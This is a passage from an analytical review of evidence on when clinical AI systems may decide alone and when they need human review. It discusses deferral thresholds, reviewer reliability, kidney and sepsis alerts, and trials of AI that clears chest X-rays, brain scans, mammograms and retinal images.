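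Researchers have also looked at options beyond answering or deferring. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking the patient for more information from passing the case to a clinician. For instance, software that renews blood-pressure tablets could ask about painkillers and so detect ibuprofen use that the patient hadn't mentioned. *DoC* (2026) studies a model that follows a conversation between doctor and patient and repeatedly chooses whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait.

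A person may not need to review the whole case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the reviews of up to 3,408 machine-learning conference submissions into ten aspects. Combined with an AI's assessment of all ten, human judgments on three predicted the reviewers' scores almost as well as human judgments on all ten. The human judgments came from a language model that read the existing reviews, so the method might work less well when reviewers score each aspect directly.

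### A test on intensive care patients

*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), a study by Mayo Clinic researchers, used past records to examine how much a hospital could safely leave to a model if it set the limit in advance. The researchers used records of 5,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care records from one hospital, and 5,000 from about 200 other American hospitals, plus an older set from the first hospital. Their models predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours and whether the patient would die in hospital.

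Yu and colleagues began with a rule that rewarded transparency. It scored each prediction on the model's confidence, the quality of its explanation and its agreement with medical guidelines, and it set a lower threshold for models with better explanations. Predictions that met the threshold could go out without individual review. Yu and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean permission to give recommendations within a supervised workflow, which is far more limited than permission to discharge patients.

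The main model made 222 errors in predicting length of stay for 1,000 test patients. The rule let through 765 predictions, of which 18.4 percent were wrong, and deferred 235, of which 34.5 percent were wrong. The deferred cases were harder, but 141 of the 222 errors still got through. One of these errors involved a 77-year-old with normal vital signs and kidney function. The model was 78 percent confident that this patient would leave within 72 hours, but the patient stayed longer.

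The explanations contributed almost nothing to these decisions. Ignoring them and deferring the 235 least confident predictions gave the same decision in 99.4 percent of cases and let through 140 errors instead of 141. The explanation score barely varied between patients, and the researchers' search for the best weights put all the weight on confidence. Three physicians also rated explanations for 50 cases, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the automated score. This part of the study is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the rated explanations contained mistakes, including normal temperatures described as fever, and the physicians knew whether each prediction had been right.

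Yu and colleagues then tried a stricter method, based on confidence alone. They chose an error limit and used one group of patients to find a confidence cut-off that would keep errors within it, with 95 percent assurance. They checked the cut-off on another group and repeated the whole process over 1,000 random splits of the test patients. For length of stay, with errors limited to 20 percent, the main model could decide only 15 percent of cases on average, and in half the splits no cut-off qualified. With a 10 percent limit, a cut-off qualified in only one of the 1,000 splits. The models that predicted death could decide 86 to 97 percent of cases under the same 10 percent limit.

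The 10 percent limit in that last result is lenient. Only 10.9 percent of the MIMIC-IV patients and 9.2 percent of those in the other hospitals died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would come close to the limit in the first group and meet it in the second. The limit also counts a missed death and a false alarm equally. It is thirty times the 0.33 percent required in the earlier example when errors did serious harm. With 500 patients to set each cut-off for length of stay, the method could not have certified an error rate below about 1.2 percent even if the model had made no errors.

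The study gives hospitals a useful procedure. They can set the limit first, see how many cases qualify, and accept that there may be none. The guarantee holds only if future patients resemble those used to set the cut-off, and nobody has yet tested whether patients do better under this procedure.

### When a person makes a good system worse

The review rule treats the reviewer as a filter that catches some share of errors. In practice, people combine the software's advice with their own judgment, and may do so badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* and find that a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person's help.

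Two opinions together could justify a treatment that neither could justify alone. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered by itself, means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, flags from both mean an 83 percent chance.

But a doctor and an AI often look at the same evidence, such as an X-ray. In the model, each estimates an unknown quantity from a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent and so counts the shared clues twice, a mistake psychologists call correlation neglect.

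The outcome depends on how much the AI's clues overlap with the person's and on the AI's precision, meaning how tightly its estimates cluster around the truth. When less than half of the AI's clues are shared, even the weakest AI's advice helps, but when more than half are shared, a weak AI's advice makes the person's decisions worse. In either case, the AI does better alone once it is precise enough. If half the clues are shared and background knowledge is worth as much as the person's own evidence, that happens when the AI is about 1.4 times as precise as the person. With very high overlap, the AI does better alone as soon as it is more precise than the person.

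This result assumes that people don't allow correctly for the overlap. A person who did would always add something, so the AI alone would never outperform the pair. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to combine evidence better and training AI to predict what people miss.

Their claim that automation eventually becomes the better choice also assumes that people do not learn while the AI keeps improving. In the model, an AI improves by using more of the clues available to it, so its accuracy is limited by what those clues contain. If much of the important evidence comes from examining the patient, the AI might use every clue it has and still not reach the crossover. The model also assumes normally distributed estimates and a loss that grows with the square of the error, and it leaves out the costs of review and delay. The model is a good reason to measure the AI alone, the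 person alone and the two together, but it gives no real-world error rate at which to remove the person.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, also evaluates the whole arrangement, including what happens to cases after they reach a human reviewer.

### Prices, confidence and rare disasters

All these calculations depend on how much weight each harm is given, and people disagree about that. Jacobs and colleagues asked groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, when to start treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The students' threshold was just over 50 percent when they listed and weighed the harms of each mistake, but about 36 percent when they decided about descriptions of individual patients. Two groups that considered a change of HIV treatment set thresholds of 24 percent and more than 40 percent. Jacobs and colleagues say there is no accepted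 standard for choosing between such methods.

Disagreement on this scale matters less if the decision stays the same across the whole range of plausible costs of an error. Gouvernet and colleagues note that Pauker and Kassirer proposed testing their conclusions this way. In the review example, software with 99 percent accuracy should act alone if an error costs less than about 3,300 and should have review if it costs more. An organisation whose estimates run from 8,000 to 50,000 does not need to agree on a figure, because review is the better choice across that range. If its estimates run from 1,000 to 10,000, the calculation cannot show which option is better.

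*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) names four costs that banks tend to omit: lost expertise, failures that affect many cases at once, the expense of bringing people back if regulators require it, and lost trust. Its scoring weights come from expert opinion within one bank's research lab, so the exact scores carry little authority. But including these costs can change whether a system should act alone. If acting alone causes a further loss of s per case, the numerator of the review rule becomes r + d − s. With costly errors and s equal to 5, the limit falls from 0.33 to 0.25 percent. If s exceeds the cost of review and delay, even software that makes no errors should not act alone.

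Deferral also depends on the system's confidence being accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of case. Suppose a system reports 99.8 percent confidence in a group of cases but gets only 99 percent of them right. Its reported confidence exceeds the 99.67 percent threshold, so it acts alone, at a loss of 100 per case. Review would have reduced the loss to 60.

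In many settings, a rough estimate of the system's chance of being right is enough. If the threshold for acting alone is 80 percent, it makes no difference whether the true chance is 88 or 96 percent. But when errors do serious harm, the threshold is close to 100 percent, and the system has to distinguish 99.5 percent from 99.8. A system that diagnoses well may still lack this skill. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites research in which medical language models with high diagnostic performance did not necessarily abstain when they should have.

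Rare disasters are the hardest problem, because a single one can account for most of the average loss and still be missing from the data. Suppose a system has a 1 percent error rate, and 99 in 100 of its errors cause a loss of 500 while the other causes a loss of 300,000. The average loss per error is about 3,500, which puts the limit for acting alone at 0.95 percent, so the system narrowly fails. A developer who examined 100 errors would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none of the larger losses, and would then estimate the average loss at 500 and the limit at 6.7 percent. The system would seem to pass easily.

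The share of errors that reviewers catch can be misleading in the same way. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors prevent much less than 60 percent of the loss if they miss the expensive ones, and much more if they catch nearly all of the expensive ones.

Lonkar sets separate limits for critical errors, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. A system has to meet every limit, even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, before anyone compares average costs. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent cases without a critical error. Lonkar argues that if no setting meets the limits, the system does not qualify to act alone, and the organisation should not relax the limits after seeing the results. When disasters are too rare to show up in any practical test, the remaining option is to reduce the damage they would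 do. Lonkar's design includes a staged rollout, which limits how many cases a hidden fault can affect before somebody finds it.

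## Experiments on systems that flag and people who decide

Human review of software's decisions is useful only if the reviewer catches enough errors. The review rule in the previous section assumed, for illustration, that reviewers catch 60 percent. Psychologists have tested how people perform when automation they have been using fails, and doctors have run trials of whether warnings help patients. In some of these studies, participants or patients did worse with the machine's help than without it.

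### What happens when automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, many of them simulations of work such as process control or flying drones. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of a task itself or took over later steps in the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out an action. People with more automation usually performed better while it worked, but usually performed worse when it failed and they had to do the task by hand. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

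The rank correlation between the amount of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to +1, was +0.51 in routine work and −0.34 after a breakdown. Six of the experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. Their correlations were stronger, at +0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation.

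This seems to put the danger at the point where advice turns into action, but the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a bad recommendation. The researchers treated following wrong advice as a sign that people had lost track of the situation, and the correlation between automation and situation awareness was weaker, at −0.29. So the meta-analysis is better evidence about how people take over from a machine than about how they catch its mistakes.

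In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the findings apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and their results were inconsistent. More automation made no difference to air traffic controllers, improved the routine performance of airline pilots, and worsened that of military personnel routing drones. Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment tested licensed operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. With more automation, the operators did no better or worse at routine work, but they understood the state of the plant better.

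These results leave very little evidence for the lumberjack effect among trained professionals doing realistic work. They don't refute it, though, because only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured what happened after a breakdown.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a more direct test of whether people catch a machine's errors. In the test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive care cases. Depending on the case, they had no AI help, a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant data, or both the percentage and the notes.

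Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who later had an emergency and low ratings to those who did not.

Participants performed 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages refer to a score based on the concern ratings, so they do not mean that twice as many patients would have been harmed. But with misleading predictions, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

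The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone. Participants who saw its wrong predictions lost their advantage over it, even though one would expect a human reviewer to be most useful in those cases. A hospital therefore cannot use its nurses' unaided performance to estimate how many errors they will catch.

The notes pointed to the patient's data, so they might have exposed a wrong prediction, but they had little effect. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away." Analysis by Morey and colleagues suggests that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers do not think that participants were careless or chose to leave the decision to the machine.

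Nearly all the participants were students, and none were treating real patients. The largest effects also come from the most extreme predictions. If misleading predictions are rare, a hospital that looks only at average performance could see an improvement and overlook the cases where its nurses do much worse.

A very accurate system's few errors may be harder to catch. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes mistakes. Suppose software is 95 percent accurate and reviewers catch 60 percent of its errors, so 20 errors get through in every 1,000 cases. If the software improves to 99 percent accuracy and the reviewers relax until they catch only 10 percent of its errors, nine get through. Patients are safer, but the reviewers now prevent one error per 1,000 cases instead of 30.

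### Kidney alerts that were almost always right

Even a correct warning that doctors notice may fail to help the patient. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, has no obvious symptoms, and hospital records mention it in fewer than half of the patients who have it. An automatic alert therefore seems like an easy improvement.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to usual care or to a pop-up alert. The alert appeared when a doctor or other clinician authorized to order treatment opened the patient's record. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9 percent in the usual-care group.

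Of the 6,030 patients the software identified as having a kidney injury, only 11 turned out not to have one, because of laboratory errors, which gives a positive predictive value of 99.8 percent. Clinicians noticed the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4 percent of patients in the alert group and 34.8 percent in the other group, and they recorded the injury more often in the alert group. But the alert gave no patient-specific recommendations, and doctors have no proven treatment for the condition as a whole. Better accuracy could not have made this alert much more useful.

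At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6 percent of the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent of those who received usual care. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

It is unclear whether the alerts killed people. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Researchers who can choose among several ways of grouping hospitals will sometimes find a striking difference by chance. But the gap in deaths was large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Two years before the trial, the death rate at the non-teaching hospitals had also been 8.6 percent, so the alert group was the unusual one.

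The researchers could not find a mechanism. Extra fluids did not account for the deaths, nor did the number of other alerts clinicians were receiving. They suggest that alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important work or pushed them to act when nothing was needed. The hospitals had run the trial without asking patients for consent, partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. The researchers call the finding a hypothesis for further research, yet they also write that their assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". The second claim goes further than the evidence allows, but the finding is a good reason to stop assuming that a warning is harmless.

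Later evidence is a little more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including this trial. Alerts made no significant difference to deaths. The risk that the injury would get worse was 9 percent lower with alerts, and 15 percent lower when the alerts came with recommendations for care. Patients in the alert groups were also 16 percent more likely to have dialysis. Doctors may have recognised more patients who needed it, or treated some who did not. The apparent benefit is uncertain because seven of the 13 studies were not randomised, and their effect on worsening injury differed from that in the randomised trials.

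### Sepsis alerts that are usually wrong

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. When researchers tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, it raised alerts for 18 percent of hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. Doctors had often already recognised the sepsis cases it did flag. Only 7 percent of sepsis cases involved a patient whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time.

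One common measure of a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own tests, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside evaluations and found 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version in all four. But at an alert threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

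At Michigan, that setting would correctly flag about 25 of every 1,000 patients, miss 16 cases, and raise roughly 160 false alarms. The true number of missed cases is higher, because the evaluation left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model identified about 42 percent of cases rather than 60 percent.

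An accuracy figure would hide these errors, as in the earlier screening example. At MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland where sepsis is less common, the model is about 95 percent accurate at the same setting, while software that never raised an alert would be 98 percent accurate.

This model is too inaccurate to start antibiotics by itself, since at least 74 of every 100 patients it treated would not have sepsis. It might still be useful as a warning. When it was right, it typically flagged patients between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the earlier warning helped patients.

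The alerts also take up clinicians' attention. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted alerts instead of patients and found about 24 false ones for every true one. Clinicians who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore all alerts, including the true ones. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts and simulated a rule that allows one every eight hours.

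In the Kenyan trial described earlier, AI Consult improved clinicians' decisions but did not clearly reduce treatment failures. Unlike the kidney alert, which only flagged a condition, AI Consult responds to what a clinician has just written about a patient, so the clinician can correct a specific mistake during the visit. This is likely one reason decisions improved.

### The dispute over clinicians in the loop

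In 2026 several medical journals published arguments that a clinician's review is a poor safeguard. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool then flags as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they must document and justify the decision, and they may be liable if the tool is right. The specialist therefore has a reason to accept the flag even when their own judgment is better.

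Toro-Tobon objects that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* adds that clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day and mostly lack the technical training to understand how the software works. In a *Lancet* article quoted by the health forum HIFA (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

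Other critics worry that reviewers do too much. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept incorrect ones that agree with what they already believe. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to the same AI, but notes that such studies cover only a small part of clinical practice.

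Two complaints about human reviewers, that they miss the software's errors and that they overturn its correct decisions, support different policies. If reviewers miss errors because they are busy or afraid of liability, developers should have to make the software safer before reviewers receive it. Removing the reviewers would save their time but would not prevent any errors. The case for letting software act alone is stronger if reviewers often overturn correct decisions, because then they are adding errors.

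Defenders of review reply that it requires more than putting a clinician in front of a screen. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who say that a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists similar requirements and proposes making developers responsible for validating updates and hospitals responsible for monitoring the software in use.

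This answers the thyroid example well. A hospital could make overriding the software as easy as accepting it, and could protect doctors who override it in good faith. It answers the Ohio State experiment less well, because participants there were free to disagree with the predictions and still did not recognise the wrong ones. They did not know when the system fails, and the notes on the screen did not give them that knowledge. Training might do so. Earlier research had found that practising with failures affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis let participants do this beforehand.

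### How many errors reviewers catch

None of these studies gives a general figure for the share of errors that reviewers catch. The kidney trial measured what happened to patients, the sepsis evaluations measured how the software performed, and the Ohio State experiment measured changes in concern.

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimates something close to it with a simulation. No nurses took part. The model assumes that a wrong recommendation leads to an error only if the nurse relies on it:

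error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy of the AI)

Reliance is the chance that the nurse follows the AI. In the model, it rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. To keep errors below 10 percent, a novice with a difficult task would need an AI with 89.4 percent accuracy, while a nurse with ten years' experience and an easy task would need only 80.6 percent. Software with no reviewer would need 90 percent, so a novice reviewing a difficult task lowers the required accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

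At 99 percent accuracy, Tajima's equation gives a reliance of about 97 percent for the novice and 57 percent for the experienced nurse. The novice would therefore catch about 3 percent of the errors and the experienced nurse about 43 percent. By the earlier calculation for costly errors, review is worth the money only if reviewers catch more than a fifth of them, which only the experienced nurse would do.

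The numbers themselves deserve little trust, because Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to experiments in which members of the public guessed whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, and based the effects of experience and difficulty on theory. Some clinical evidence supports the effect of experience. In an experiment that Tajima cites, Kücking and colleagues asked 223 physicians and nurses to assess wounds, and those with more experience were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

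In one of the speed-dating experiments, participants relied on a system described as poor nearly as much as on one described as good. They agreed with about 75 percent of predictions when told the system was 60 percent accurate, and with 82 percent when told it was 95 percent accurate.

The equation also assumes that a nurse who rejects the AI's advice is always right. In Tajima's second version, nurses who override the AI can be wrong. If experienced nurses are right 80 percent of the time on easy tasks, they and the AI together make errors in at least 8.6 percent of cases, even when the AI is perfect. This happens because nurses in this version override correct and incorrect advice equally often. Such a reviewer helps only if they are more accurate than the software, which is hard when the software is right 99 percent of the time.

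Real reviewers can do better if they override wrong outputs more often than right ones. A hospital can only find out whether its own reviewers do this by testing them. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and software together on cases where the software does well, moderately and badly, though they acknowledge this is slower and more expensive than testing the software alone.

Such a test is especially hard to run on very accurate software. At 99 percent accuracy, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 ordinary cases to see 100 errors. A hospital could save time by planting errors, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes are likely to stay more alert than they would in normal work. The test would then overstate how many errors they catch.

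## Studies of AI that clears medical images without a radiologist

Researchers have tested deferral on chest X-rays. The software reads every image first and issues the report itself if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. It sends all other images to a radiologist, as before, so the only change is that no radiologist reads the images it clears.

Letting AI clear images on its own is attractive mainly because hospitals are short of radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the UK has 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs, and that about 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. In the workflow they propose, the doctor who ordered an X-ray could still ask a radiologist to look at it after the software had cleared it.

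### How many X-rays the software can clear

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) combined 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Across them, the software had a sensitivity of 97.8 percent, so it would have cleared about 1 in 45 abnormal images. The share of images it could handle alone ranged from 15.0 to 99.8 percent and averaged 42.3 percent. In the largest study done in routine practice, covering 575,549 X-rays in Moscow, the share was 54.8 percent.

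The 42.3 percent is a weak guide to what a hospital should expect. In their review, Vasilev and colleagues call it a weighted average, but it is the simple mean of 12 datasets, so a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of images would give about 77 percent. For some studies, they also used the share of normal images cleared instead of the share of all images cleared. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, but still conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice. Their best evidence is the Moscow study, which Vasilev also led.

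Two of the largest studies had almost the same accuracy but very different results for patients with abnormal X-rays. The reviewers calculated these counts from each study's published rates.

| | Moscow | India |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 575,549 | 1,012,851 |
| Abnormal X-rays | 260,348 | 3,033 |
| Abnormal X-rays that the software cleared | 290 | 1,011 |
| Share of abnormal X-rays missed | 0.1% | 33% |
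| Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In both studies, about one cleared X-ray in 1,000 was abnormal. But the software in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, and its accuracy stayed high only because so few X-rays were abnormal. The share of abnormal X-rays differed between the studies, perhaps partly because radiologists have no agreed standard for a "normal" chest X-ray, as Nash and colleagues point out.

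### Why a low specificity can be tolerable

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial product on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (a sensitivity of 99.1 percent), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images (a specificity of 28 percent).

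Its accuracy was therefore 79 percent, which would be very poor for a system that made the final diagnosis. But a false alarm here only sends a normal image to a radiologist, who would have read it anyway without the software. The patient is no worse off, and the hospital saves less work. In this case it would save very little, since the 120 normal images made up 7.8 percent of the total.

False alarms could still do some harm. Nash and colleagues warn that they may bias the radiologist who reads the image next and lead to unnecessary investigations. A hospital could reduce this risk by not showing radiologists the software's result.

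The high sensitivity is also less reassuring for a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared. The Danish system cleared 130 images, and 10 of them, or 1 in 13, were abnormal. Most patients at these hospitals had abnormal X-rays, so the software had few normal images to clear.

A clearance is more likely to be right where most people are healthy. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated another product on 522 X-rays ordered by general practitioners and outpatient clinics in England, of which 88 percent were normal. The software cleared 348 and was right about 346 of them, or 99.4 percent. One of the two errors was a lung nodule that turned out to be cancer. In the other case, a follow-up scan found nothing wrong. With so few images, the true share of wrong clearances could be as high as 2 percent. Kumar and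 colleagues calculate that about 11 percent of clearances would have been wrong if only a quarter of the X-rays had been normal. Most of the authors worked for the company that makes the product.

In the Danish study, radiologists' routine reports identified 72.3 percent of the abnormal images and 93.5 percent of those with critical findings, both well below the AI's results. The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers judged radiologists by the text of their reports, and a radiologist may leave out a minor finding that makes no difference to the patient.

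A later study by Plesner's group, from 2024, looked at how serious the errors were. When the researchers set the AI to be about as sensitive as the radiologists' reports, it missed critical findings in 2.2 percent of cases, while the radiologists missed them in 1.1 percent, according to the medical news site HCPLive. Plesner says the radiologists missed fewer because they consider the patient's clinical situation, which the AI does not. Plesner therefore argues that AI that reports alone "has to be more sensitive than the radiologist" to maintain the standard of care. If that is right, matching a radiologist's accuracy is not enough to justify removing the radiologist.

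### What a stricter setting costs

A hospital can make the software more cautious by raising the confidence threshold for clearing an image. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen et al., 2024) compared two thresholds on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

| | Default setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays cleared | 753 | 314 |
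| Cleared X-rays with urgent findings | 28 | 4 |
| Cleared X-rays with critical findings | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction in radiologists' workload | 36% | 15% |

The stricter setting cut the urgent misses by six-sevenths and the savings by more than half. Of the 439 X-rays that only the default setting cleared, 24 had urgent findings, or about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 79 of those that the stricter setting cleared. A hospital that judged the default setting by its average miss rate would underestimate the risk of clearing those additional X-rays.

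The 2024 Danish study found a similar pattern. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that the AI could clear 24.5 percent of unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1 percent of the remarkable ones, and 47.1 percent while missing 1 percent. Allowing it to miss 2 percent raised the share only to 52.7 percent.

A stricter setting does less to prevent misses of conditions the software was not designed to find. The Dutch researchers used a product that scores ten abnormalities, and counted an X-ray as normal if all ten scores were low. One of the four urgent misses at the stricter setting was a mass near the root of the lung, which a CT scan had confirmed. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that the software missed it because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. At least one of the other three misses was a harmless lymph node, which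 earlier and later scans showed to be stable.

### Brain scans, where the AI had to judge every case

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared AI working alone with radiologists who could see the AI's results. Both looked for bleeding inside the skull on 3,409 brain scans from 67 Moscow hospitals, and 1,101 of the scans showed a haemorrhage. Three commercial AI products had a combined accuracy of 90.1 percent, while the radiologists reached 99.5 percent.

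Most of the gap came from false alarms: the AI raised 293 and the radiologists four. Khoruzhaya and colleagues conclude that this rate makes autonomous use impossible. That is fair for AI that makes the final diagnosis, but the X-ray studies show that false alarms matter much less if the AI only clears scans and leaves the rest to people.

The misses are a better reason not to let these products act alone. The products had to give an answer on every scan, and they missed 45 haemorrhages. If the hospitals had let them clear scans at the same setting, they would have cleared about 2,060, and roughly 1 in 46 of those patients would have had a haemorrhage that nobody was looking for. A stricter setting might have been safer, but the study did not test one.

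The AI had detected all 12 of the haemorrhages that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed. The radiologists were free to ignore the AI's results and evidently did so in those 12 cases. Together, the two could have caught every haemorrhage the study identified, though someone would have had to check 297 false alarms. Both may have missed others. The experts who decided which scans showed bleeding had seen the AI's results and the radiologists' reports, so they could easily have overlooked a haemorrhage that neither had detected.

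The study had no group of radiologists working without AI, so we cannot tell from it whether the AI helped. In earlier research that Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite, radiologists were 99.2 percent accurate with AI and 99.5 percent accurate without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI may therefore have contributed little to the 99.5 percent in the Moscow study.

### Mammograms, where the AI removed the second reader

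In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, so AI can replace one reading and still leave the other. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

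Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from recalling more healthy women. AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000), a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. The results narrowly met that standard, since they are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise.

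The trial is strong evidence that software can decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram, but radiologists still read every image, so it did not test whether software could clear one without them. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images, which may have helped a single radiologist find cancers that two would have missed without the marks.

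Researchers are also considering letting AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) notes that more than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all their screening time on healthy women.

### Eye screening, where 87 percent was enough

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to diagnose patients without a clinician also interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives neither result.

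In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2 percent and its specificity 90.7 percent. It missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild eye disease and fully analysable results. An almost identical version had reached 97 percent sensitivity in the laboratory. The researchers' likely reasons for the drop include photographs taken by staff with only four hours' training and a stricter reference standard, which used images covering more than twice as much of the retina.

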